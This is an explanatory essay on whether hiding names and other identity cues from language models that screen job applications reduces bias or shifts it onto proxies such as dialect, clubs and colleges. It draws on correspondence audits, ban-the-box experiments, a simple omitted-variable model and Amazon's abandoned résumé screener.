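# Does hiding names and other identity cues from language models reduce bias, or move it to proxies?

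## What it means to hide a cue, and how bias could survive

Redaction, also called anonymisation or de-identification, means deleting names, addresses, photographs and similar details from a job application before anyone judges it. Recruiters, especially in the public sector, adopted it to protect applicants from discrimination by human readers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read some applications, and employers redact those too. Whether this protects applicants depends on how much the rest of the application reveals about their identity and how the model uses that information.

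A résumé can suggest an applicant's race and gender even after software has deleted the name and address. For example, an applicant for a job in information technology might list active membership of the Morehouse College alumni technology network and write an opening statement that uses phrases from African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed variety of English. Morehouse is a historically Black college for men in Atlanta, and an American reader could guess the applicant's race and gender from these cues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added almost exactly this alumni line to anonymised résumés. Some versions named Morehouse or Howard University, and others named Emory or Georgetown, whose students are mostly White.

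Careful redaction can leave such a line in place. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a CV sorter that runs on a Dutch national platform for academic vacancies. The sorter deletes names, contact details, birth dates and national identifiers but deliberately keeps institution names, because they bear on how well a candidate suits the post. It also misses some identifiers. On 300 synthetic CVs, it removed every e-mail address but only 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers, and an earlier version missed every name with a middle initial.

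### Cues, proxies and recoverability

An *identity cue* is a detail that openly signals a person's group, such as a name, pronoun, photograph or stated nationality. A *proxy* is a detail that correlates with the group without stating it, such as a dialect, hobby, club, college or postcode. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) lists spoken languages, student activities, volunteering and hobbies as proxies that usually remain after redaction. Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. The distinction between cue and proxy is partly a convention. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) counts a name on a résumé as a proxy for gender, whereas redaction rules treat it as an identity cue.

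*Recoverability* is how accurately a person or program can guess someone's group from the redacted text. Researchers mainly measure it by asking a language model for the applicant's likely background, as Tan and colleagues did, or by training a separate classifier. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) trains a classifier on German résumés, using little more than weighted word counts. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by a classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

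High recoverability does not establish that anyone was treated worse, because a model may be able to identify an applicant's background and still give the same score. Chen and Xiao (2026) found roughly that combination in *Beyond the Name*, so they insist on measuring recoverability and treatment separately.

### How a model screens, and how to measure a gap

In the simplest arrangement, an employer gives the model an instruction, the job advertisement and a résumé, and asks for an answer in a fixed form. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies do this with general-purpose models not adapted to hiring. The answer may be a yes or no on whether to call the candidate, or a score, say from 0 to 100, which software can turn into a ranking. The Dutch sorter uses its scores to propose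 the order in which a committee reads applications. Alternatively, the model may receive two résumés and pick the better one.

The answer format alone can create a disparity. When Chen and Xiao forbade ties in side-by-side comparisons, minority-coded résumés appeared to win only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones. When they allowed ties, seven of their nine models returned a tie for at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared. Dialect bias seems to behave differently. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that comparison enlarges a bias that exists even without it.

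A *paired gap* is the difference in outcome between two applications that are identical except for one cue. The method comes from the *correspondence audit*, in which researchers send employers matched applications, usually differing only in the name, and count the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) ran the same test on language models with 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, approved only the White-named profile in 953 pairs and only the Black-named profile in 443. In all other pairs, both profiles got the same answer, so they add nothing to the gap. The paired gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

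Strictly speaking, that figure measures the effect of a name, not of race, because the experiment varies race only through the name. For this reason, *What's in a Name?* (2024) treats such gaps as possible evidence of what American law calls disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that burdens one group) rather than disparate treatment (deliberately treating people differently).

A *group gap* is the difference in outcome between real groups of applicants, whatever the cause. It covers the effects of names and proxies, as well as any difference in experience or training, including differences that earlier discrimination produced. Economists use matching terms. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) define "direct" discrimination as unequal treatment of people with identical files, "systemic" discrimination as disparities in a decision that result from earlier unequal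 decisions, and "total" discrimination as the two together.

One of their experiments shows how much the measures can differ. They gave fictitious résumés male or female names at random, had a language model write a recommendation letter for each, and showed the results to real hiring managers. The managers' ratings hardly differed when a male and a female name came with the same letter, but male candidates received a 21% higher wage when each name came with the letter written for it. The difference came from the wording of the letters, so a test that swapped only the name would have found almost nothing, and deleting the name would have changed little. A wide gap between groups, however, does not by itself prove that the screener is biased, because it may reflect real differences in qualifications.

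### Two ways for bias to survive

The claim that "bias moves to proxies" can refer to two different events, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100 and gives a typical majority applicant 70. It gives equally qualified minority applicants 7 points fewer, deducting 4 for a recognisable name and 3 for belonging to a particular club.

Now delete the name. If the club still costs 3 points, the gap falls to 3. Those 3 points are a *remaining proxy effect*: an effect of the club that was there while the name was visible and that survives the name's removal. Nothing has moved. The employer has removed more than half of the gap and can now see the rest. (Had the club cost nothing, deleting the name would have closed the gap altogether.)

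Suppose instead that the club lowers the score by 6 points once the name is hidden. The gap is then 6 points, of which 3 were there before redaction and 3 are new. The new part is *substitution*, an increase in the weight given to a proxy because the name is hidden. Redaction still narrows the gap, but by 1 point instead of the 4 the employer expected.

If the name was an advantage, hiding it can leave minority applicants worse off. Suppose the name adds 4 points to their score and the club subtracts 3. They lead by 1 when the name is visible and trail by 3 when it is hidden, even if the model gives the club no more weight than before. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*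 (2026), however, all 19 models tested gave lower average hireability ratings to texts in AAVE than to texts in Standard American English. The two experiments set different tasks, so they do not prove that a single screening decision combines both effects, but a model could plausibly reward the name and penalise the dialect.

One reason a proxy may gain weight when a name is removed is that it becomes the best remaining evidence of the person's group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all applicants belong to the minority, a certain name is 19 times as common inside the minority as outside it, and membership in the club is 4 times as common. The name alone puts the chance that an applicant belongs to the minority at 95%, and adding the club raises it to just under 99%. Without the name, the club raises the chance from 50% to 80%. If a model's penalty rises with its estimate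 of that chance, the club will increase the penalty far more on a redacted résumé than on a complete one.

That mechanism needs the model to infer the group and respond to the inference. A proxy can also act directly. A model may mark down a dialect because the sentences look informal to it, whoever wrote them, and then the penalty has no obvious reason to change when the name goes. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) separates the two routes for prompts written in AAVE, using a reading-level score for the form of the text and the model's own guess about the writer's race for the inference. Form mattered in eight of nine combinations of model and task. Inferred race mattered in three of the six where the researchers could estimate it; one model almost never guessed that the writer was Black, so for that model the second route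 could not be tested. So substitution is likelier with some models than with others. (Systems that an employer retrains on redacted records can also shift weight for a purely statistical reason, the omission of a variable that correlates with others, but a ready-made language model does not change its internal weights when someone deletes a name.)

Human employers have done something close to substitution. "Ban the box" laws in the United States forbid employers to ask applicants about criminal convictions. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* summarises a field experiment in New Jersey and New York City, in which the gap in callbacks between White and Black applicants grew sixfold at the companies that had to drop the question. Race became a stand-in for the hidden record, the reverse of hiding names, where other details could become stand-ins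 for race. The experiment makes substitution credible in people but does not show whether language models do it.

### The experiment that tells them apart

A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate a remaining proxy effect from substitution, because a gap of 6 points on redacted résumés might be entirely old. The way to find out is to vary both details at once. Researchers prepare each résumé with the name shown or hidden, and cross that with the proxy present or absent. In the invented example, where the name costs 4 points, a minority applicant's scores would be:

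| | Without the club | With the club | Cost of the club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name shown | 66 | 63 | 3 |
| Name hidden, no substitution | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| Name hidden, substitution | 70 | 64 | 6 |

The interaction, in statistical terms, is the penalty for listing the club when the name is hidden minus the penalty when the name is shown. Here it is 0 without substitution and 3 with it. The subtraction also removes any effect that redaction has on all résumés equally, such as when a blank in place of the name makes them look unfinished.

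Published experiments often fill in only half of this table. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, scored 60 Japanese résumés under male and female names, then again with the names redacted, and found that redaction removed nearly all of the advantage of female names. But they did not vary a proxy. Without names, the "male" and "female" versions of a résumé are the same text, so the gap between them has to disappear however the model treats hobbies or colleges. Karvonen and Marks, in their college test, and Tan and colleagues filled in the other half by changing proxies on résumés that had no names. A disparity in these tests shows that proxies matter after redaction, but not whether they mattered less before it.

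Any visible name belongs to some group, so a thorough version of the full design uses names typical of each group as well as no name. The "proxy absent" condition is also hard to set up. Tan and colleagues deleted the whole section on languages and interests from their baseline résumés because, they reasoned, almost any hobby carries some social association. But Chen and Xiao, using a similar baseline, found that models that had to choose a résumé tended to pick the one with the extra section, even when its contents pointed to no group. Karvonen and Marks avoided that problem by swapping one college for a comparable one, though the two colleges may differ in prestige as well as in the race of their students.

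Yes-or-no decisions can mislead too. If the pass mark in the table above is 65, the club turns a pass (66) into a fail (63) when the name is shown. With the name hidden and no substitution, both versions pass, so the club seems to have no effect even though it still lowers the score by 3 points. With substitution, the club again turns a pass into a fail, and the decisions don't show that its effect on the score has doubled. A good experiment therefore records both scores, which are the safer measure of substitution, and decisions, which are what affect applicants. It also has to be large, because with independent applications spread evenly over the four conditions, estimating an interaction takes about four times as many applications as estimating an average effect with the same precision.

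People disagree about what such experiments would find. Supporters of redaction hold that the name itself causes much of the unequal treatment, so hiding it makes decisions fairer. Sceptics hold that dialect, clubs and colleges reveal the same information, so the bias persists or shifts to those cues. Others warn that hiding identity cues can harm the applicants it is meant to help, because it also removes a name that was helping them, or context that would have led a reader to judge the rest of the file more generously.

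## The case for hiding names: a name alone changes how people decide

Supporters of redaction point to experiments in which researchers send employers equally good applications under different names, and some names get fewer replies. Since the applications differ only in the name, the name must cause the difference. A reader who never sees the name cannot respond to it, so hiding names should remove that part of the unequal treatment.

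Hiding names keeps recruiters from acting on them, whether they dislike Black applicants or assume that Black applicants are less productive on average. It does this without changing anyone's mind. The evidence for hiding names comes mostly from correspondence audits of human employers.

### How a correspondence audit works

Economists used to look for discrimination by using survey data to compare Black and White workers with similar education and experience. These comparisons prove little, because employers see many things about applicants that surveys leave out. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by writing the applications themselves for an experiment in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Later audits borrowed much of the experiment's design.

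They began with real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group. To avoid sending out a copy of a real person's résumé, they used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago résumés in Boston, and changed the schools and former employers to match the new city.

Next, the researchers needed names that readers would associate with one race. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s to find first names that were far more common among Black babies than White ones, or the reverse. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, and dropped the names that people often misread. These included Maurice and Jerome, although both are distinctively Black names by frequency.

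For each job advertisement, the researchers usually picked four suitable résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black name and the other a White name. They added a randomly chosen local address and a phone number that led to a voicemail box, sent the applications (mostly by fax), and counted the employers who called or e-mailed to arrange an interview.

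The random assignment of names supports the causal claim. Each employer received four different résumés, since anyone would notice the same one arriving twice. But over thousands of applications, random assignment left the two groups with almost identical qualifications. White-named applicants averaged 7.86 years of experience and Black-named applicants 7.83, and 72% of each group had a college degree. A difference in replies could then come only from the names or from luck, and luck becomes implausible as the number of applications grows. The gap in replies found by an audit of employers is therefore an average over many résumés, whereas a researcher can show a language model the same résumé twice, changing only the name.

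### How large the gap is

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. An applicant with a White name therefore needed about 10 applications to get one callback, while an applicant with a Black name needed about 15. A White name raised the chance of a callback as much as eight more years of experience would have. Most employers showed no difference, largely because 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Employers who did treat the applicants differently favoured the White names more than twice as often as the Black ones.

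A better résumé also helped applicants with White names more than those with Black names. The callback rate for White names rose from 8.5% with a weaker résumé to 10.8% with a stronger one. For Black names it rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, which could be chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that recruiters with many applications may stop reading when they see a Black name, before reaching the qualifications, but they did not test this. If they are right, hiding the name would do more than remove a fixed penalty, because recruiters would also read the rest of the résumé.

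A much larger audit found a smaller gap. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county. They usually sent eight applications per job, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively White ones. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, an average gap of 2.1 percentage points.

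Some later papers give a different number for this experiment. Gao and colleagues report 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers, and conclude that the 2.12-point gap they found in GPT-3.5-turbo is larger than the human one. But the model's gap is almost exactly the same as the average employer gap in the original paper.

The gap was 9% of the contact rate for Black-named applicants at the 108 companies, against 50% in Boston and Chicago. That contrast overstates how much less biased the large companies were. They contacted about a quarter of all applicants, so a gap of the same number of points was a smaller share of their contact rate. If they had contacted only 6.45% of Black-named applicants, a gap of 2.1 points would have been about 33% of that rate.

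The gap also varies widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of companies with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. They identified 23 companies as very likely to discriminate, and expected about one of the 23 to be a false positive. According to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*, the car retailer AutoNation contacted White-named applicants 43% more often than Black-named ones. The effect of hiding names would therefore range from large to almost none, depending on the company.

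By contrast, men and women received the same number of contacts on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An employer that relied on the average could wrongly conclude that it had nothing to gain from hiding applicants' gender from its own recruiters.

The type of job may also matter. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men each received 18% to 28% fewer callbacks than White men. The gap for Black men was 5.1 percentage points in management but only 1.7 in office and administrative support.

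Braun and colleagues think that names matter most when recruiters judge something vague, such as leadership, and least when they can check applicants against fixed criteria. To test this, they randomly gave some applicants a sales internship or programming and data skills. In jobs with more checkable criteria, these credentials narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points respectively, apparently enough to close it, although the estimates are imprecise. The credentials did not narrow the gap in jobs that left more to judgement.

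If this explanation is right, redaction should help most in jobs where recruiters rely on their impressions. Those are probably also the jobs where a club or a college can influence recruiters most. But other audits do not clearly show that the type of job matters. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no reliable difference between occupations, and in the audit of 108 companies, the link between racial gaps and job tasks was no longer significant once the researchers compared jobs within the same company.

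### Whether the gap is closing

Hiring discrimination has not declined overall, so there is still reason to hide names. In *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, Quillian and Lee (2022) combined 90 field experiments from six Western countries, with about 174,000 applications. For each experiment, they calculated how many applications a minority applicant had to send for each one sent by a majority applicant to get the same number of callbacks. This ratio rose by 0.01% a year, which is effectively no change. Discrimination fell in France from very high to high, and it rose in the Netherlands.

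*Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) found that White applicants in the United States had received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants since 1989, and 24% more than Latino applicants. *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* combines 97 field experiments and reports significant discrimination against non-White natives in all nine countries it covers.

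Hiring discrimination can rise and fall with the economy even when its long-term trend is flat. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) reanalysed 283 audits with about 1.4 million applications and found that ethnic discrimination in Western Europe grows when unemployment is high, perhaps because employers with many applicants can reject good ones and still fill the job. It found no such pattern in North America.

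These results strengthen the case for redaction because it does not rely on recruiters' good intentions. All six countries in the trend study have banned racial discrimination in employment for decades, and open support for it has declined, yet the gap in callbacks remains.

### What the gap measures

A name can suggest class as well as race. If distinctively Black names are more common in poorer families, an employer who calls Greg but not Jamal may be reacting to Jamal's presumed background. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using birth records that included the mother's education. Among mothers of girls named Aisha, 77% had finished high school, compared with 31% for Latonya. If employers were responding to class, résumés with the name Aisha should have received more callbacks, but they received them 2.2% of the time and those with Latonya 9.1%. With only about 200 résumés per female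 name, any one comparison could be due to chance, but across all the names, those given by better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks in any group. Kline and colleagues, who used many more names, also found no reliable differences between first names of the same race and sex.

Neither check rules out the possibility that employers associate all distinctively Black names with poverty. This hardly matters for redaction, because deleting a name removes any clue it gives about class as well as race.

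Some names are weak signals of race, which matters more. Braun and colleagues report that when the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis tested names that audits use, people recognised Black first names as Black 75% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time when a typically Black surname followed. When a recruiter misses the signal, the audit records equal treatment, so it understates how recruiters treat applicants they know are Black. Many real applicants also have names that reveal little about their race, and Black applicants with such names have less to gain from hiding them.

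Another objection comes from the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, who criticised an older kind of audit in which researchers sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews. They pointed out that two people are never identical, however carefully researchers match their height, clothes and manner. Written applications solve that problem, but part of the critique still applies to them, because employers may believe that two groups are equally able on average and still think that one varies more.

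Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer wants people with an ability of at least 70, and that a résumé suggests 60. The employer expects the abilities of applicants with this résumé to follow a bell curve around 60, with a standard deviation of 10 for White applicants and 5 for Black applicants. By that reasoning, a White applicant has a 16% chance of reaching 70 and a Black applicant has a 2% chance. If the résumé instead suggests 80 and the standard deviations stay the same, the chances become 84% and 98%, so the employer now favors the Black applicant.

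The size of a gap, and even its direction, can thus depend on how strong the researchers made the résumés, so a gap of 2.1 or 3.2 points may not apply to another employer's applicants. This is a weaker objection to redaction, because an employer who holds such beliefs still needs a name to act on them.

A gap in callbacks can overstate the harm to applicants, because losing an interview means losing a job only if the interview would have led to an offer. It can also understate the harm. Braun and colleagues cite 2020 work by Quillian and others that found larger gaps in job offers than in callbacks. Either way, hiding a name protects an applicant only until the employer meets them. To learn whether the extra interviews lead to jobs, we need to look at trials that actually removed names.

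### The clues that audits hold fixed

Some applicants already remove racial cues from their résumés themselves. In a 2016 study in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Kang, DeCelles, Tilcsik and Jun found that Black and Asian applicants who "whitened" their résumés in this way received significantly more callbacks, even from employers who said they valued diversity. Bertrand and Mullainathan had similarly found that employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" did not treat Black names any better than other employers did.

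Whitening a résumé is closer to redacting it than swapping names is, but the two still differ. An applicant may change a first name and also leave out membership of a Black student association, which removes a proxy as well as an identity cue, so the gain cannot all be due to the name. A whitened résumé also competes against others that still show names, and it may lead the employer to assume that the applicant is White, whereas a redacted one leaves the employer unsure of the applicant's race.

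Most audits deliberately change only the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan decided against signalling race through membership of a minority organisation because membership might convey more than race. Changing only the name makes its effect easier to isolate, but it also gives Black-named and White-named applicants the same kinds of schools, jobs and hobbies on paper. Real applicants often differ in these details. Deleting the names would therefore automatically close the gap in an audit, but real applications would still contain proxies for race.

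Addresses are a partial exception, because some audits vary them too. In Boston and Chicago, the callback rate rose by about half a percentage point for each 10-point increase in the share of college graduates in an applicant's neighbourhood. The benefit was about the same for Black and White names. If that pattern held after names were hidden, recruiters would still mark down applicants from poorer districts, which would be a remaining proxy effect.

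*We choose this CV because we choose diversity* describes a Swedish experiment in which an applicant's neighbourhood made no difference to callbacks overall. But applicants with a foreign background received fewer callbacks if they lived in a stigmatised area than if they lived in a more privileged one. Similarly, in the audit of 108 American companies, listing an LGBTQ club from high school lowered the contact rate of White-named applicants by 1.6 points but did not lower that of Black-named applicants.

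So the same detail can count differently under different names, which makes the effect of redaction hard to predict. Without a foreign name beside it, the Swedish address might lose its effect. Or recruiters might treat the address as a sign of foreign background, which would be substitution. The audits cannot show which would happen, because every application in them had a name.

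## The case that bias moves to proxies

Sceptics of redaction argue that proxies for identity remain in real applications. Their argument predates today's language models and comes from research on programs that learn from past records. According to this argument, ordinary data contains many clues to a person's group, so deleting the field that states the group does not remove the information. A program that learns without that field will then rely more on the remaining clues.

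### Why the group survives deletion

Computer scientists use the term *fairness through unawareness* for the idea that a system is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes such as race and sex (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*). *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls the same idea "fairness through blindness" and explains how it fails. A decision-maker can replace an open test for group membership with another test that gives nearly the same answer, because the data encode group membership more than once. The paper calls this discrimination based on redundant encoding.

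For example, a man could delete his sex and whether he was interested in men or women from his Facebook profile, but an informal study found that the sexual preferences of his male friends could still predict his own. An older example is redlining, in which lenders deny services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or people of colour.

Proxy discrimination can happen without anyone intending it. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if no one knows it exists. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expect such discrimination to become a bigger problem as AI systems improve and data sets grow.

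Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, applied the argument to employment law, where the details that reveal an applicant's group are often also relevant to the job. An applicant's college, for example, gives some information about both their training and their background. Removing everything that correlates with race or sex might leave an employer with very little information about the applicant. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation with a protected trait is too much, or how relevant a detail must be to justify keeping it.

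Prediction tools used by American courts and police have the same problem. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) surveyed eight common tools for predicting crime or reoffending. All eight leave out race but use past crime or criminal history, which partly reflects where police make arrests. Some also leave out education or employment, for no clear principle.

Most specialists now accept the basic point. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports that blindness "finds little favor in the research community", and Ceccon and colleagues call it ineffective because of redundant encoding. Redundant encoding means that a program could reconstruct the group, but it does not explain why the program would do so or how much of the original gap would come back. We need some algebra to answer those two questions.

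### What a model learns when the group is missing

Suppose an employer trains a simple scoring model on its past ratings of applicants. Training means choosing the weights that best reproduce those ratings. Let *a* be 1 for a minority applicant and 0 for anyone else, and let *x* be 1 for a member of a certain club and 0 for a non-member. If the employer includes both, the model is:

rating = constant + *b* × *x* + *d* × *a* + error

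Here *b* is the effect of the club and *d* is the effect of the group, which is how many points minority applicants gained or lost compared with others who had the same file.

Now the employer deletes *a* and trains the model again. The club still carries some information about *a*, and the best straight-line guess of *a* from *x* has a slope of Cov(*x*, *a*) / Var(*x*). The covariance, Cov, measures how far club membership and group go together, and the variance, Var, measures how much membership varies among applicants. Substituting that guess for the missing *a* gives the new weight on the club:

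new weight = *b* + *d* × Cov(*x*, *a*) / Var(*x*)

The *b* term was present before the identity cues were hidden, so it is a remaining proxy effect. Everything after the plus sign is substitution, which economists call omitted-variable bias. Yang and Dobbie use the same derivation for risk scores in criminal courts.

In an invented example, half of all applicants belong to the minority, and past recruiters took 4 points off their ratings, so *d* is −4. The club's members include 80% of minority applicants and 20% of the others. Recruiters ignored membership, so *b* is 0.

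Half of all applicants belong to the club, so the variance of membership is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minority club members make up 40% of all applicants but would make up 25% if membership and group were unrelated, so the covariance is 0.15. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 0.6, so the weight on club membership moves from 0 to −4 × 0.6 = −2.4. Since 80% of minority applicants and 20% of the others belong to the club, the average gap between the groups is 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 points, or 36% of the original 4.

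In this example, deletion removes 64% of the gap, a worthwhile reduction, but it also changes who is penalized. The old model subtracted 4 points from every minority applicant and nothing from anyone else. The new one subtracts 3.2 points from every club member and 0.8 from every non-member, whatever their group. A minority applicant outside the club now loses far fewer points, but a majority applicant inside it receives most of a penalty that past recruiters applied to minority applicants.

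The 36% is the square of the correlation between club and group. With several proxies, the corresponding figure is the share of variation in group membership that they explain together, so weak proxies can add up. The table assumes that the groups are the same size and that the proxies are independent within each group, meaning that an applicant who has one proxy is no more likely than others in the same group to have another.

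| Number of proxies | Share of gap restored if 80% of one group and 20% of the other have each proxy | Share restored if 60% and 40% have each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 74% | 17% |
| 10 | 85% | 29% |
| 50 | 97% | 68% |

One hobby with a 60/40 split hardly matters, but ten of them together restore more than a quarter of the gap. An employer checking one item at a time could easily overlook this, because the weight on each hobby shifts by only about 0.6 points. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, uses a distinction from earlier work between a simple proxy, which is a single feature linked to the group, and a complex proxy, which is a set of features that reveals the group only in combination. Tests for proxies tend to look for the simple kind.

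Yang and Dobbie give an example in which the proxy, a criminal record, also helps predict the outcome independently of race. They invented 100 defendants, half Black and half White, and gave a criminal record to eight in ten of the Black defendants and three in ten of the White ones. In a model that included race, a record raised the predicted chance of missing a court date by 54.1 percentage points, and being Black raised it by another 33.0. When they left race out, the effect of a record grew to 70.7 points. The average gap in predicted risk between the two groups fell from 60 points to 35. It would have fallen to 27 if a record had kept its 54.1-point effect instead of also standing in for race.

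### When the argument is weaker

The formula needs a group effect to begin with. If past ratings contain none, *d* is 0 and the proxies have nothing to absorb. Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues fit this. They took standard data sets, changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data, and varied the strength of the proxies. Biased outcomes combined with proxies did far more damage than having too few examples from the group, which is the problem that regulators usually stress. (The group effect need not come from prejudice, though. It may also stand for a real difference that the rest of the file does not record.)

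The table also overstates how much many proxies reveal together if they overlap. When everyone in the rowing club went to the same college, knowing the college adds nothing to knowing the club. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues tested this in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (2023), using the health records of about 5.2 million American patients. They trained a program to predict race from names and home locations, then added more than a thousand other details, including insurance, allergies, diagnoses and medical procedures. Averaged over racial groups, the AUC rose only from 0.893 to 0.907.

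That result favors redaction, which removes names and places, the best clues. When the researchers withheld both, everything else in the records combined never did as well. But most of those records were codes and measurements, and prose may reveal more. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of clinical notes in which models distinguished Black patients from White patients with an AUC of up to 0.83, although more than 40 physicians could not do so from the same notes. A résumé falls somewhere between a coded record and a page of prose, so how much it reveals has to be measured.

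### Employers who could not see a criminal record

The clearest case of substitution comes from an experiment on "ban the box" laws, which bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. With the records hidden, race became a stand-in for them. Supporters had hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, since Black Americans are more likely to have a conviction. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each law took effect in 2015.

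Agan and Starr sent the applications in pairs, one from a Black applicant and one from a White applicant, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction. They used the many companies that had never asked about convictions as a comparison group, because the laws did not change those companies' forms. They measured how much the racial gap in callbacks changed at companies that had to drop the question, then subtracted the change at companies that had never asked it. This removes the effects of changes common to all employers over the same months, such as a shift in the local job market.

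Agan (2018), in *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, gives the callback rates behind the main result:

| | Before the law, with a conviction | Before the law, no conviction | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 8.0% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| White applicants | 8.7% | 14.1% | 14.8% |

When employers could see whether applicants had a conviction, the callback rate was 0.7 percentage points higher for White applicants than for similar Black applicants, with or without a conviction. The gap grew to 4.5 points once employers could no longer see this information. In relative terms, White applicants' advantage in callbacks rose from 7% to 43%. (An earlier draft, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), gave the second figure as 45%.) White men with convictions gained the most callbacks, while Black men without convictions received fewer than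 before.

Employers seem to have relied too heavily on race as a clue to criminal records. After the law, they called back White applicants at about the rate they had called back White men with clean records. They called back Black applicants at the rate expected if they assumed that more than half had a conviction. The 2016 draft cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, against 6% of everyone else. If employers had assumed those rates, the table implies that they would have called back about 12% of Black applicants and 14% of White ones, a gap of less than 2 points. This calculation is rough, since young male applicants differ from the whole population and callbacks may have changed for other reasons. But Agan and Starr also conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of real differences in conviction rates. A proxy can therefore gain more weight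 than the statistics justify, which the algebra above does not allow for.

Employers did not use every available clue, either. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a one-year gap in employment, and whether they had a high school diploma or a GED, the equivalency certificate for people who did not finish high school. A gap or a GED might have suggested a criminal past, but neither had a significant effect on callbacks.

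One weakness of the experiment, which Agan and Starr acknowledge, is that they could not choose at random which companies asked about convictions. Comparing each company with itself over time deals with much of this problem, but the two kinds of company could still have changed differently for other reasons.

Economists disagree more about what the laws did to employment. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, studied actual jobs. Agan says an earlier version found that employment fell among young Black men without a college degree. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, Shoag and Veuger concluded instead that the laws helped low-skilled African American workers and probably hurt women, who are less likely to have a conviction. Research on the opposite policy, in which states put criminal records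 online, points to a similar trade-off. One study in the 2016 draft's review found that Black people without records did better, but young Black men as a whole seemed to do worse.

These disputes matter more for judging the laws than for the question here, because a policy can raise employment overall and still make recruiters rely more on race when they choose whom to call. The experiment is direct evidence that recruiters did so, at least for entry-level jobs in two places.

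### Two earlier cases from trained software

Software that screens text has had the same problem with proxies. The best-known case is a résumé screener that Amazon began building in 2014 and later abandoned, which rated candidates from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on interviews with people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms, and trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

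By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system's ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but could not rule out that the models would find other ways to sort candidates by gender. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

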